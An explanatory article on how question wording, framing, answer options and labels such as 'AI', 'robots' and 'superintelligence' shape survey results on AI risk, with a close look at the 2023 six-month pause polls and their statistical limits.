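# Question wording, framing and order effects in surveys about AI risk

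## How a survey question can change its answer

Pollsters who study AI risk ask the public, and sometimes AI researchers, how much AI worries them, what they want governments to do about it and how likely they think a catastrophe is. The answers depend partly on how the pollsters ask. A wording effect occurs when the words of a question change the answers. A framing effect occurs when presenting the same issue from a different perspective or in a different format changes the answers, and an order effect occurs when earlier questions or answer options change them.

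These effects were known long before polls about AI; the best-known wording experiment dates from 1941 and concerned free speech. Polls about AI are more prone to them than polls on most subjects, because pollsters have not agreed on what to call AI or how to measure opinion of it. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies. They found that surveys asked about AI, algorithms, robots, digital technologies or automation, and that few tested measures carry over from one study to the next. They also warned that some pollsters show respondents arguments on both sides before asking the question, and that people who cite the result often leave this out.

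### The four steps of answering

A few words in a survey question can change the answer even of someone who already has an opinion. In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) divide answering a question into four steps. Respondents work out what the question is about, recall some relevant beliefs and feelings, combine them into a judgment, and fit that judgment to one of the answers on offer. They recall only a sample of what they believe about the subject, especially in an interview, where interest is low and time is short. That sample overrepresents the beliefs that are easiest to recall.

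Unfamiliar subjects cause the most trouble at the step of understanding the question. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. Among people who had just answered a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favoured the bill, 17.5% opposed it and the rest did not know. Among those who had first answered unrelated questions, 12.5% favoured it and 25% opposed it. The inflation questions had apparently led some people to take the bill for an anti-inflation measure. When the researchers scattered the inflation questions through the questionnaire, support was only 8.8%. In a follow-up with a different unfamiliar issue, the effect of the preceding block disappeared once the question itself made clear what the issue was.

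A single word in a question can change what respondents recall as they answer. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, cite work from the Vietnam period in which mentioning communism raised support for American involvement in the war, and mentioning that President Johnson favoured a policy raised support for that policy. Respondents already knew that the enemy was communist, but they gave this fact more weight when the interviewer had just mentioned it.

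At the judgment step, people need a standard to judge by, and an earlier question can supply one. For example, Americans were far more willing to admit communist reporters to the United States if they had first been asked whether American reporters should be able to work in Russia. Numbers people have just seen can also serve as a standard, which psychologists call anchoring.

The last step depends on the answers available. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a British government survey in which 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the reverse, and 43% chose a middle option, that risks and benefits were equal. Someone who read only the first two figures would conclude that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one, and would miss the largest group. Without the middle option, the people in that group would have had to pick a side or decline to answer,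 and the published figures don't show which side they would have picked. Respondents may also change an answer at this step so that it agrees with something they said earlier or sounds acceptable to the interviewer.

### Forbid and allow

In 1941, Donald Rugg asked some respondents, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" (as worded in Macmillan's textbook page *It Depends How You Ask*). He asked the others the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Logically, to forbid something is not to allow it, so the share who said no to "forbid" should have matched the share who said yes to "allow". *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reports that the share who said no to "forbid" was 21 percentage points higher.

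Rugg's explanation was that "the 'forbid' phrasing makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". If so, the wording has its effect early in the answering process, by changing what people think the question is about or what it brings to mind. Later research supports other explanations. *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, which reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults, traces the gap to indifferent people. They don't want the thing forbidden but aren't inclined to say it should be allowed either, so they answer no to whichever question they get. Bregje Holleman, in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, concluded that people with similar attitudes translate them differently into the available answers, and that both questions are equally valid.

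If Holleman is right, the two groups in such an experiment are about equally tolerant of the speeches, and their answers differ because of how strong they consider the acts of forbidding and allowing. A newspaper could then accurately report the result from one wording and still mislead its readers about the result from the other. Anyone who polls on whether to ban, pause or permit a technology faces the same choice of verb.

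The size of the gap is hard to predict. Many researchers have repeated the experiment, including Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, whose 1981 book is a standard source on question wording. Kamoen and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of this work by Holleman, in which the average effect was large but varied so much that some experiments can be expected to show the reverse. Wording effects were also inconsistent in their own study. In twelve Dutch experiments, readers rated texts on thirteen pairs of opposites, such as "clear" and "unclear", and only five pairs showed an effect that held across the experiments. Readers rated a text as more personal when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was, by 0.59 points on a scale of about seven. The typical variation between experiments was larger than this effect, at 0.81 points. Schuman and Presser found that adding "or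 oppose" to a question that already implied that option made little or no difference.

### Opinions about things that do not exist

The political scientist George Bishop asked Americans whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had invented, should be repealed. A third of his respondents took a firm position on it, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a notice about his work.

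Interviewers in those early experiments accepted "don't know" but did not suggest it. Bishop and his colleagues then tried explicitly offering the answer "haven't thought much about this issue". In one such experiment, which HuffPost describes, the share with an opinion on the non-existent act fell from 24% to 4%. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) tested three invented issues and attributed the answers largely to the pressure that an interview puts on people to say something.

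Offering an explicit "don't know" option also has a large effect on answers about real issues. In his review *Nonattitudes*, Smith (1981) reported that it typically raises the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. When a 1978 survey asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7% said they didn't know if the question didn't offer that option, and 22.4% if it did. Surveys about AI seldom offer it. Dreksler and colleagues found a "don't know" option in only 11% of the questions in their database.

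*Fictitious Issues Revisited* (2010) concluded that people who give an opinion on an imaginary law work out what the question probably means and answer that, so they are not necessarily guessing. It found such opinions more often among people who called themselves interested in politics, and less often among those who knew more about it. The conclusion fits the Monetary Control Bill result. In polls on unfamiliar AI policies, answers may be sincere and sensible but still concern a policy that respondents have inferred from the question's wording.

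### How much opinion is there to measure?

Three accounts of what lies behind unstable answers have shaped the field, and they differ on whom a change of wording should affect.

The political scientist Philip Converse studied a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Individuals' answers often changed between interviews, with correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 over two years. National opinion had barely moved, and Smith explains that the correlations over four years were typically as high as those over two, whereas they would have been lower if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse proposed that the public consisted of people with a fixed opinion and people with none, who picked an answer more or less at random. He called the second group's answers nonattitudes.

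Converse tested this with the people who switched sides between the first two interviews. If nobody truly changes their mind, these people must all have been guessing, and their answers in the second and third interviews should be unrelated. The model fitted almost perfectly on a question about the government's role in power and housing. It came close on the other questions, and Converse allowed for a small number of people who had really changed their views.

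Critics of Converse, including Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson, argued that attitudes were stable and that vague questions caused the noise in the answers. Smith did not fully accept either position. He thought that there was no sharp line between attitudes and nonattitudes, and that Converse had never made clear how meaningless an answer must be to count as a nonattitude.

If Converse is right, a filter should remove many of the people without opinions, as it did for the Public Affairs Act, and a change of wording should not change the answers of people with settled opinions. But random guessing does not easily explain Rugg's result. People who guess at random would say yes half the time whether the question used "allow" or "forbid", which would pull both versions towards an even split and make the gap smaller. Something other than chance must push the answers in a consistent direction.

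Zaller and Feldman argued that most people have reasons to favour each side of most issues. In their view, a respondent answers by averaging over the reasons that happen to be in mind, and recent thoughts are more likely to be among them. One teacher in their data strongly favoured more government spending in May, because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher had a real reason for each answer. When Zaller and Feldman had respondents talk through an issue before answering, roughly three quarters showed some sign of conflict over it.

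On this account, wording affects answers by changing which considerations come to mind, so it should most affect people with mixed feelings. Zaller and Feldman cite an experiment by Tourangeau and others that supports this. Among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and also called it very important, earlier questions shifted answers by 19 points on average, ranging from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence spending. Other respondents' answers did not shift at all. This is evidence against the idea that only ignorant or indifferent people respond to context. It also suggests that when many people feel both hope and fear about a subject, their answers will depend on wording even if they follow it closely. Zaller (2012) later conceded that the model leaves out attitudes that are harder to shape.

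The psychologist Jon Krosnick emphasized the effort it takes to answer a survey question carefully. Some respondents settle for an answer that is good enough, which he called satisficing. They may search their memory only briefly or not at all. They might take the first option that seems reasonable, agree with whatever the question asserts (which survey researchers call acquiescence), prefer the status quo, or say "don't know". Krosnick expected more satisficing when the question is hard, when the respondent is less skilled at such tasks, and when motivation is low. Effects of layout and option order should therefore grow towards the end of a long survey and shrink when the question is simple.

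His account also complicates the case for a "don't know" option. If some people choose it to avoid thinking, then some of the 20 to 25 points that Smith reports are real opinions that the survey failed to record. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, still found the four-step model productive and treated satisficing as a useful supplement that takes motivation into account.

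The three accounts are harder to separate in a poll than in theory. A single question on AI risk may reach people who have firm views, are torn, are in a hurry or have never considered the matter, and the topline percentage combines all their answers.

### Testing a difference

The standard way to test whether wording matters is a split-sample experiment, or split ballot, in which the pollster draws one sample and randomly assigns each respondent a version of the question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, knowledge and everything else, so a difference in answers larger than chance would produce must come from the version. The comparison is valid even if the sample represents the country badly, though a poor sample limits how far the result applies to other people.

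How large a difference could chance produce? Let p1 and p2 be the proportions that give a certain answer to each version, and n1 and n2 the numbers of respondents. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one random sample to another, is

SE = √( p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2 )

In an invented poll with 500 people per version, 60% support a policy under version A and 52% under version B. The standard error of the difference is √(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.52 × 0.48/500), or about 3.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 6.1 points. The difference is 8 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 14. Since the interval excludes zero, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the interval is wide, so the wording effect could be trivial or very large.

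The difference between versions A and B is statistically significant, even though their ranges overlap slightly. Version A has a margin of error of 4.3 points and version B has one of 4.4, so the ranges overlap from 55.7% to 56.4%. Readers often treat overlap as a sign that two results don't really differ, which is wrong here. Weighting a sample to match the population usually widens the margins, and the simple formula doesn't account for this.

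Suppose version B had drawn 57% support. The difference is 3 points, the margin is still 6.1, and the interval runs from −3 to 9. These data are consistent with a wording effect of 9 points, enough to turn a 54% majority into a 45% minority, even though a report might say that wording had "no significant effect". If a change of wording truly moves support by 5 points from around 50%, an experiment with 500 people per version will detect it only about one time in three. Detecting it four times in five takes about 1,570 people per version. Showing that wording makes little difference requires a narrow interval close to zero. With 5,000 people per version, the margin is about 2 points. Results for subgroups, such as one party's voters or people under 30, have wider margins than the overall result because they rest on far fewer respondents.

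Much of what people say about wording in AI polls rests on comparing results from separate surveys rather than on split-sample experiments. Dreksler and colleagues calculate that a random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The difference between two such samples has a margin of about 4.4 points. These margins cover only chance, and the polls may also differ in date, recruitment method, use of an interviewer and earlier questions. Some online panels also contain people who give bogus answers. Dreksler and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center estimate that such people make up 4% to 7% of panels that anyone may join, and that their answers consistently lean positive. In a split-sample experiment they fall about equally into both halves, but they alone can create a gap between two polls from different panels.

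Zaller and Feldman describe a case from 1986 in which *The New York Times* found that 37% of black Americans approved of President Reagan and *The Washington Post*, shortly afterwards, found 23%. The results differed because the *Post* used black interviewers, who told respondents that they were taking part in a study of what black Americans thought, and asked the question about Reagan first. Someone who saw only the questions and the percentages could easily have attributed the 14-point gap to the wording or to a fall in Reagan's popularity.

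## The six-month pause polls of 2023

On 29 March 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, had signed an open letter urging developers to stop work on more powerful AI for six months. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the proposed pause applied to training models larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and not to all AI research or to systems already on the market.

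A few days later, on 3 April, the polling company YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that "more than 1,000 technology leaders" had signed a letter urging a halt to work on "certain large-scale AI systems" for "at least six months world-wide", over fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of those asked, 69% supported a pause (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

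Respondents had learned who wanted a pause and why, but not that anyone objected to it. They also had to decide what "some kinds of AI development" meant, which could cover much more than the pause proposed in the letter. After journalists and social media users criticized the poll, YouGov ran a second one with 1,000 adult US citizens from 7 to 11 April, this time including a split-sample experiment.

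### Three versions of the question

YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions. The short version contained only the final question and did not mention the letter. The supporters-only version repeated the wording of 3 April. The two-sided version added that critics thought the letter "overstated risks" and endangered research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits".

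Support was 57% with the short version, 61% with the supporters-only version and 60% with the two-sided one. Opposition was 22%, 19% and 20%, which left about a fifth of each group unsure. YouGov concluded that wording "seems to have little effect here, at least for the wording tested". (Some later accounts, including AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls, give 58% for the short version, probably because they add up two rounded percentages.)

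The experiment was too small to say much more than that. An even split of 1,000 people gives about 333 per version. By the formula for a difference between two proportions, the standard error for the short and supporters-only versions is

SE = √(0.57 × 0.43/333 + 0.61 × 0.39/333) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

and the 95% margin of error is about 7.5 points. Telling people about the letter and its signatories raised support by 4 points in this sample, with an interval from about −3.5 to 11.5. The effect of adding the critics was −1 point, and the interval runs from about −8 to 6.

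These margins are too narrow because they ignore weighting. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), which repeated the short version in June, had weights with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.627. A common approximation multiplies the margin by √(1 + 0.627²), or 1.18. If the April weights varied about as much, the margin on the 4-point difference was nearly 9 points.

Even without the correction for weighting, YouGov would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it was about 11 points or more. Its chance of detecting a 4-point difference was less than 20%. To raise that to 80%, it would have needed about 2,400 people per version. YouGov had more than enough respondents on 3 April, when it asked all 20,810 of them the same question. If it had split that sample three ways, it could have measured the effect to within about 2 points.

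YouGov's conclusion is a reasonable description of its results, and the company limited it to the versions it had tried. But the data don't show that naming supporters or opponents makes no difference, because the experiment could not rule out an effect of 10 points, which would matter a great deal in a close contest. The experiment did rule out that the one-sided preamble had created the lead for a pause. People who read nothing about the letter favoured a pause by 57% to 22%, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

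The design may also have made the wording matter less than it would in another survey. All three groups first answered questions about human extinction, including how likely AI was to cause it, so even the short version, which had no preamble, came with some context. Someone who has just considered whether AI could end the human race may learn little from being told that technology leaders fear "profound risks". Many respondents had probably also heard of the letter, since Musk's signature had made it news. If so, some people in the short-version group knew who the supporters were without YouGov telling them.

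The preamble also combined several details: the number of people who had signed the letter, their description as technology leaders, their reason for seeking a pause, and the pause's worldwide scope and restriction to large-scale systems. Some of these details could have raised support while others lowered it. For example, a respondent might trust the signatories but doubt that other countries would comply. The experiment measured only the combined effect, so it can't isolate the influence of the endorsement.

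### The same wording, a week apart

YouGov's mention of critics accounts for only one of the nine points between the 69% support in the first poll and the 60% for the two-sided version. In the supporters-only group, which read the same words as the respondents of 3 April, 61% favoured a pause.

That 8-point fall has a margin of error of about 5 points, or 6 after allowing for weighting, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The wording can't be the cause either. The polls differed in other ways, but nobody varied those at random. The first poll covered adults and the second adult citizens, though the two populations overlap heavily. Respondents in the first poll had just been asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence. Those in the second had been asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and more of them worried about nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change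 than about AI. That comparison might have made a pause seem less urgent, but thinking about extinction could equally have made it seem more urgent.

YouGov pointed out that it ran the first poll shortly after the letter came out. Publicity may have raised support for a few days, but if so, the effect wore off quickly and support then held steady. The short version drew 57% support in April and 56% in June, and AI Impacts lists another YouGov poll that found 58% in August. The second sample also seems to have been no less worried about AI in general. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, although the questions before that one also differed between the polls and could have hidden a change.

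### Support at 51%

The lowest estimate of support for a pause that April came from Rethink Priorities, a US think tank. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) modelled their question on YouGov's but wanted to reduce demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the researcher wants. They replaced the thousand signatories with "some" technology leaders, added a short account of the opposing view, attributed to "other technology leaders", and let respondents say they were neutral. They estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose it, with 20% neutral and 4% answering "don't know".

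| Poll, April 2023 | What respondents read | Number asked | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Supporters' case | 20,810 | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Question only | about 333 | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Supporters' case | about 333 | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Both sides | about 333 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
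| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | Both sides, "some" leaders on each | 2,444 | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

Elsey and Moss suggested that their more neutral framing might explain the lower support. YouGov's experiment offers little evidence for this, since adding the critics lowered support by only a point. But YouGov set more than a thousand leaders against unnamed "critics", whereas Elsey and Moss gave the two sides similar numbers and the same standing. Respondents may care less about hearing a counterargument than about whether people who know the technology disagree. This remains a guess, because no one randomly assigned the two questions within one sample.

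The neutral option probably explains part of the gap, but less than it first appears to. A middle option was the most popular answer in the British survey described earlier, but here the share who took no side was only 4 points higher than in YouGov's two-sided version, apparently because many of the people who chose "neutral" would otherwise have said they were unsure. The remaining 5 points of the fall in support correspond to higher opposition, which a neutral option shouldn't cause, since it normally draws people away from both sides. That increase is small enough to be chance, once weighting is taken into account.

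Differences between the samples could produce the same pattern. Elsey and Moss recruited through Prolific, a website where people take paid studies, and set no quotas for who could take part. They then modelled how answers varied with characteristics such as age, education, income and party, and adjusted the results to match the adult population. This corrects for having too many graduates, but not for having graduates who are unusually interested in technology. YouGov found that frequent users of AI tools were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause, but also more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure. If Prolific's members used these tools more than other Americans did, that would help explain why Elsey and Moss found more opposition and few "don't know" answers. They checked for one related bias by weighting their results for how often people used the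 internet, and the estimates barely changed. Interview mode is an unlikely cause, because people answered all of these polls online.

Elsey and Moss called support "robust" across framings, which is fair if it means that more people support a pause than oppose it. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version, and Elsey and Moss found more support than opposition in every demographic group they examined. The size of the majority is much less certain. Support was 69% in one poll and 51% in another taken within eleven days of it, and it is unclear how much of the 18-point difference came from the question.

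### Pauses with a price or no end date

All of these questions described a short pause with no stated downside for the respondent. The critics in YouGov's question mentioned benefits that society might lose, but only in general terms. No group read that a pause might delay a medical treatment, eliminate jobs or let China catch up. Neither YouGov nor Elsey and Moss varied the length of the pause or said who would enforce it. A voluntary six-month pause is a mild proposal, and people may agree to it without thinking much about what it would involve.

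Other polls asked about stricter measures, but differences in date and sample make them hard to compare. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, worked with YouGov to ask 1,001 voters about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". AI Impacts lists the result as 49% in favour and 25% against, compared with 56% and 20% for YouGov's short version a month earlier. The mention of legal enforcement may have reduced support, but the question also left out the six-month limit and referred to research instead of development.

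A ban was far less popular than a pause. In March, shortly before the letter appeared, the polling company Public First asked about "banning new research into AI"; 24% thought it was a good idea and 48% a bad one. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) summarized that year's polls as showing that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. The choice of verb may explain some of the difference, as it did in Rugg's experiment with "forbid" and "allow". But most of it may not be a wording effect, since ending research is a different policy from pausing it.

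A pause without a fixed end can be popular. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 US adults about pausing work on systems that outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". The survey found 67% in favour and 16% against. The question mentioned that "some experts" had proposed the idea and did not mention opponents, but it also gave people a reason to think the pause would achieve something.

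One later question did mention a drawback of slowing down, though it asked about the pace of development and not a pause. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. Fox News did not ask a comparable group the same question without the reference to China, so we can't tell from the poll how many people that argument won over.

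## "AI", "robots", "AGI" and "superintelligence": what the name changes

The polls on a pause nearly all called the technology "AI". Other surveys ask about robots, algorithms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Sometimes two names refer to the same technology, as when one researcher writes "algorithm" and another writes "AI" for software that sorts job applications. Any change in answers caused by the name is then a wording effect. But AGI and superintelligence usually mean something more capable than the AI people use now, so someone who welcomes AI and opposes superintelligence may be giving consistent answers to two different questions.

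### Who needs careful management?

*General attitudes toward AI* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans that included an experiment changing only the name. Each respondent read a statement that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management, with the term chosen at random. The question came from a European Union survey, in which 88% had agreed.

Across the three versions, 82% of the Americans agreed, 6% disagreed and 12% didn't know. On a scale from −2 (totally disagree) to 2 (totally agree), the average was 1.49 for "AI", 0.03 lower for "AI and robots" and 0.09 lower for "robots". Chance could easily explain the 0.03 difference. The 95% interval for the difference between "robots" and "AI" runs from about −0.19 to 0.01.

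A question that nearly everyone answers the same way is a poor test of a label's effect. Among those with an opinion, 93% agreed. Suppose that opinions follow a bell curve and that one name raised everyone's support for careful management by a fifth of a standard deviation. Agreement would rise from 50% to 58% on an evenly divided question, but only from 93% to about 95% on this one. With about 590 people per version who had an opinion, the margin of error on that comparison is 2.7 points, so the experiment would probably have missed an effect that a more divisive question would have detected.

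The strength of agreement could have varied more, since only 52% agreed totally and another 30% tended to agree. The averages account for strength and make a large effect unlikely. They can't show how the label would affect views on which people differ. People who want better engineering standards and people who want all AI research to stop can both agree that AI needs careful management.

### What people think the words cover

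In their second experiment, Zhang and Dafoe tested what people take the words to mean. They randomly gave each respondent one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics), without a definition, and asked which of ten products used it. According to the researchers, all ten used AI or machine learning.

Of those asked about AI, 64% ticked social robots, 63% virtual assistants such as Siri, 56% driverless cars, 55% smart speakers and 54% autonomous drones. Most did not tick Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. The term affected the answers for nine of the ten products, all except social robots, even after a correction for running ten tests. People asked about automation ticked about one product more than those asked about AI, and people asked about robotics about half a product fewer, after an adjustment for how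 long they spent on the survey.

Some of the low figures reflect carelessness. Only 68% of those asked about robotics ticked "industrial robots", even though the name includes the word "robots", and people who finished the survey very quickly or very slowly ticked fewer products. But carelessness can't explain the differences between the terms, because respondents were assigned to them at random. Zhang and Dafoe also suggest that the figures were low because many people knew little about AI, or had stopped regarding a technology as AI once it became common.

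People thought of different products depending on the name, but changing "AI" to "robots" hardly affected whether they wanted careful management. These findings are compatible, since a person might want careful management of both a search engine and a driverless car. The name could matter more for a question whose answer depends on the product, such as whether AI will cause accidents. The percentages for individual products can't describe the public today, because the survey took place four years before ChatGPT appeared.

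### "Algorithm", "computer program" and "AI"

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two experiments on names for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, the paid-study website Elsey and Moss also used. More than three quarters of participants lived in the United Kingdom.

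The first experiment had 397 participants and ten terms, so about 40 people saw each one. They rated statements such as "'the term' has intentions", with the assigned name filled in, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average scores for four of the terms:

| Term | Familiar | Controllable by humans | Human-like | Capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.98 | 3.52 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
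| Algorithm | 3.26 | 3.69 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
| Computer program | 3.80 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Robot | 2.54 | 3.93 | 1.90 | 3.85 |

The choice among the ten terms accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the technology seemed, but only 14% in how controllable and how human-like it seemed. The control ratings are probably the most relevant to questions about AI risk. Participants rated both computer programs and robots about 0.4 points easier to control than artificial intelligence. The gap between "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" was half as large and could be due to chance.

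Langer and colleagues then asked whether the system would do better or worse than a person at thirteen tasks, including weather forecasting, medical diagnosis and judging job interviews. The label made no detectable difference. The largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other term was 0.14 points on a five-point scale, about the size of its standard error. Ratings varied far more by task. Diagnosing mental illness scored 1.7 points below identifying faces. The researchers suspect that comparing the system with a human led participants to read every term as simply "not a human". If so, the result might not apply to questions that ask about a system's abilities without that comparison.

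In the second experiment, 622 people each read one of two short stories about an employee called Chris. In one, a system assigned Chris to check part of a factory machine. In the other, it judged Chris's performance at a call centre by analysing recorded calls. The stories came from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, who had called the system an algorithm. Langer and colleagues used that word and five other names, as well as a version in which a human manager made the decision. Each combination of name and story had 40 to 48 readers, who rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7.

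| Who or what decides | Fairness, judging performance | Trust, judging performance | Fairness, assigning work | Trust, assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
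| Human manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |

When the system judged performance, "artificial intelligence" scored lowest on both measures. The gap was statistically significant against "algorithm" and "sophisticated statistical model", but not against "computer program". When the system assigned work, the labels mattered much less for fairness, and "sophisticated statistical model" fell from the best-rated of the six names to the worst.

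In the call-centre story, "algorithm" scored an estimated 0.72 points higher for fairness than "artificial intelligence", and in the factory story the estimated gap was about 0.1. Langer and colleagues describe the advantage of "algorithm" as an overall one, but their statistical model lets the effect of a name differ between stories and uses the call centre as its baseline, so the 0.72 estimate applies only there. No name had a consistent advantage. Changing the story raised the fairness score for "artificial intelligence" by 2.6 points, more than twice the largest gap between two names.

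The label had no detectable effect on a third measure, procedural justice, which averages seven items such as whether the procedure was free of bias and whether Chris could appeal. Langer and colleagues suggest that small shifts in opposite directions may cancel out across the items. If so, that is a reason to distrust an effect found on a single question, and most polls on AI risk report single questions.

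Langer and colleagues also argue that the choice of name can determine whether a study replicates. Lee had found no significant difference between trust in an algorithm and trust in a manager when the task was assigning work. Langer and colleagues also found no significant difference from a manager for "robot" or "computer program", but they found significantly lower trust for the other four names. But one of those four was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so the name can't explain why the results differ. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was also only 0.2 points below trust in "robot", a gap that could easily be due to chance, even though only "artificial intelligence" differed significantly from the manager.

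### Forecasts for three kinds of advanced AI

None of these experiments used the terms most common in debates about catastrophic risk. In 2023 the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked US adults when three kinds of advanced AI would exist. The Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, reports median forecasts of two years for AGI, five for human-level AI and five for artificial superintelligence. It left the terms undefined because it wanted to record how people understood them.

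Many researchers use AGI and human-level AI to mean nearly the same thing, so the names probably explain much of the three-year gap between them. People new to the term may think "general" sounds like a lower bar than "human-level". The same survey's question about a ban referred to AGI "smarter than humans", which is close to what others call superintelligence.

The identical forecasts for human-level AI and superintelligence are harder to interpret. Some respondents may have expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI almost at once, as some AI researchers do. Others may have taken both terms to mean "very advanced AI", or chosen five years because it is a round number. The medians alone can't distinguish these possibilities. The survey also didn't randomly assign each respondent one term, so being asked about several kinds of AI may have affected their answers.

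Survey respondents may take "human-level" to mean more than ability. In a US poll by Public First, which Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) reported in *What does the public think about AI? US, 2024*, more than 40% thought an AI would need to feel emotions to be as smart as a human. People who think this might give a late date for human-level AI while expecting machines to outperform people at most jobs soon. In the same poll, 28% said an AI as smart as a human already existed.

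Even among people who follow AI closely, forecasts depend on how a question defines AGI. The Sentience Institute notes that in December 2023, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected "weak" AGI in 2026 but AGI under another of the site's definitions in 2032.

### Support for building it

People are generally less keen on more advanced AI. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that could outperform typical people at almost all economically relevant tasks. On a five-point scale, average support for developing it was 0.24 points lower than for developing AI (margin of error 0.04). Because the same people answered both questions, a difference between samples can't explain the gap. But the questions described different technologies, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of a name.

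Public First's May 2024 poll found that only 23% of Americans thought it was a good idea to try to create a superintelligence, which the report defines as "an AI significantly more intelligent than any human". The remaining 77% were not all opposed, since respondents could also have been unsure. Forty-four percent of respondents said they hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to build one. More respondents thought a superintelligence was likely to seek power for itself (47%) than expected it to radically accelerate economic growth (about 30%).

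In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, published a poll of 2,000 US adults that avoided the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". According to the pollster's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents instead read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which would "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks", and "superhuman AI", which would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks".

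Answers about expert-level and superhuman AI were similar on most points, apart from an outright ban. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 17% said that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and 30% said the same of superhuman AI. Adding the people who would allow development only after proof of safety brings the shares to 56% and 64%. The share content with normal commercial development or something faster was almost the same, at 17% for expert-level AI and 16% for superhuman AI. (The pollster's summary gives the expert-level figure as just under one in ten, which doesn't match its detailed figures.) About 12% of all adults opposed building superhuman AI, but not expert-level AI, under current conditions.

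The 13-point rise in support for a permanent ban can't be attributed to the word "superhuman". Respondents had also read that superhuman AI might arrive within weeks of expert-level AI, and that critics warned of "extreme" risks rather than the "significant" ones in the earlier description. They had already answered questions about expert-level AI, which invited a comparison. Superhuman AI would also be more powerful, which is a good enough reason to want it banned. Opinion barely changed on competing with other countries, the one benefit worded identically in both lists. 60% called it a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 59% called it a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

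| Survey | Name | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | AGI | None | Median forecast: 2 years |
| | Human-level AI | None | Median forecast: 5 years |
| | Artificial superintelligence | None | Median forecast: 5 years |
| Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024 | Superintelligence | More intelligent than any human | 23% call trying to create it a good idea |
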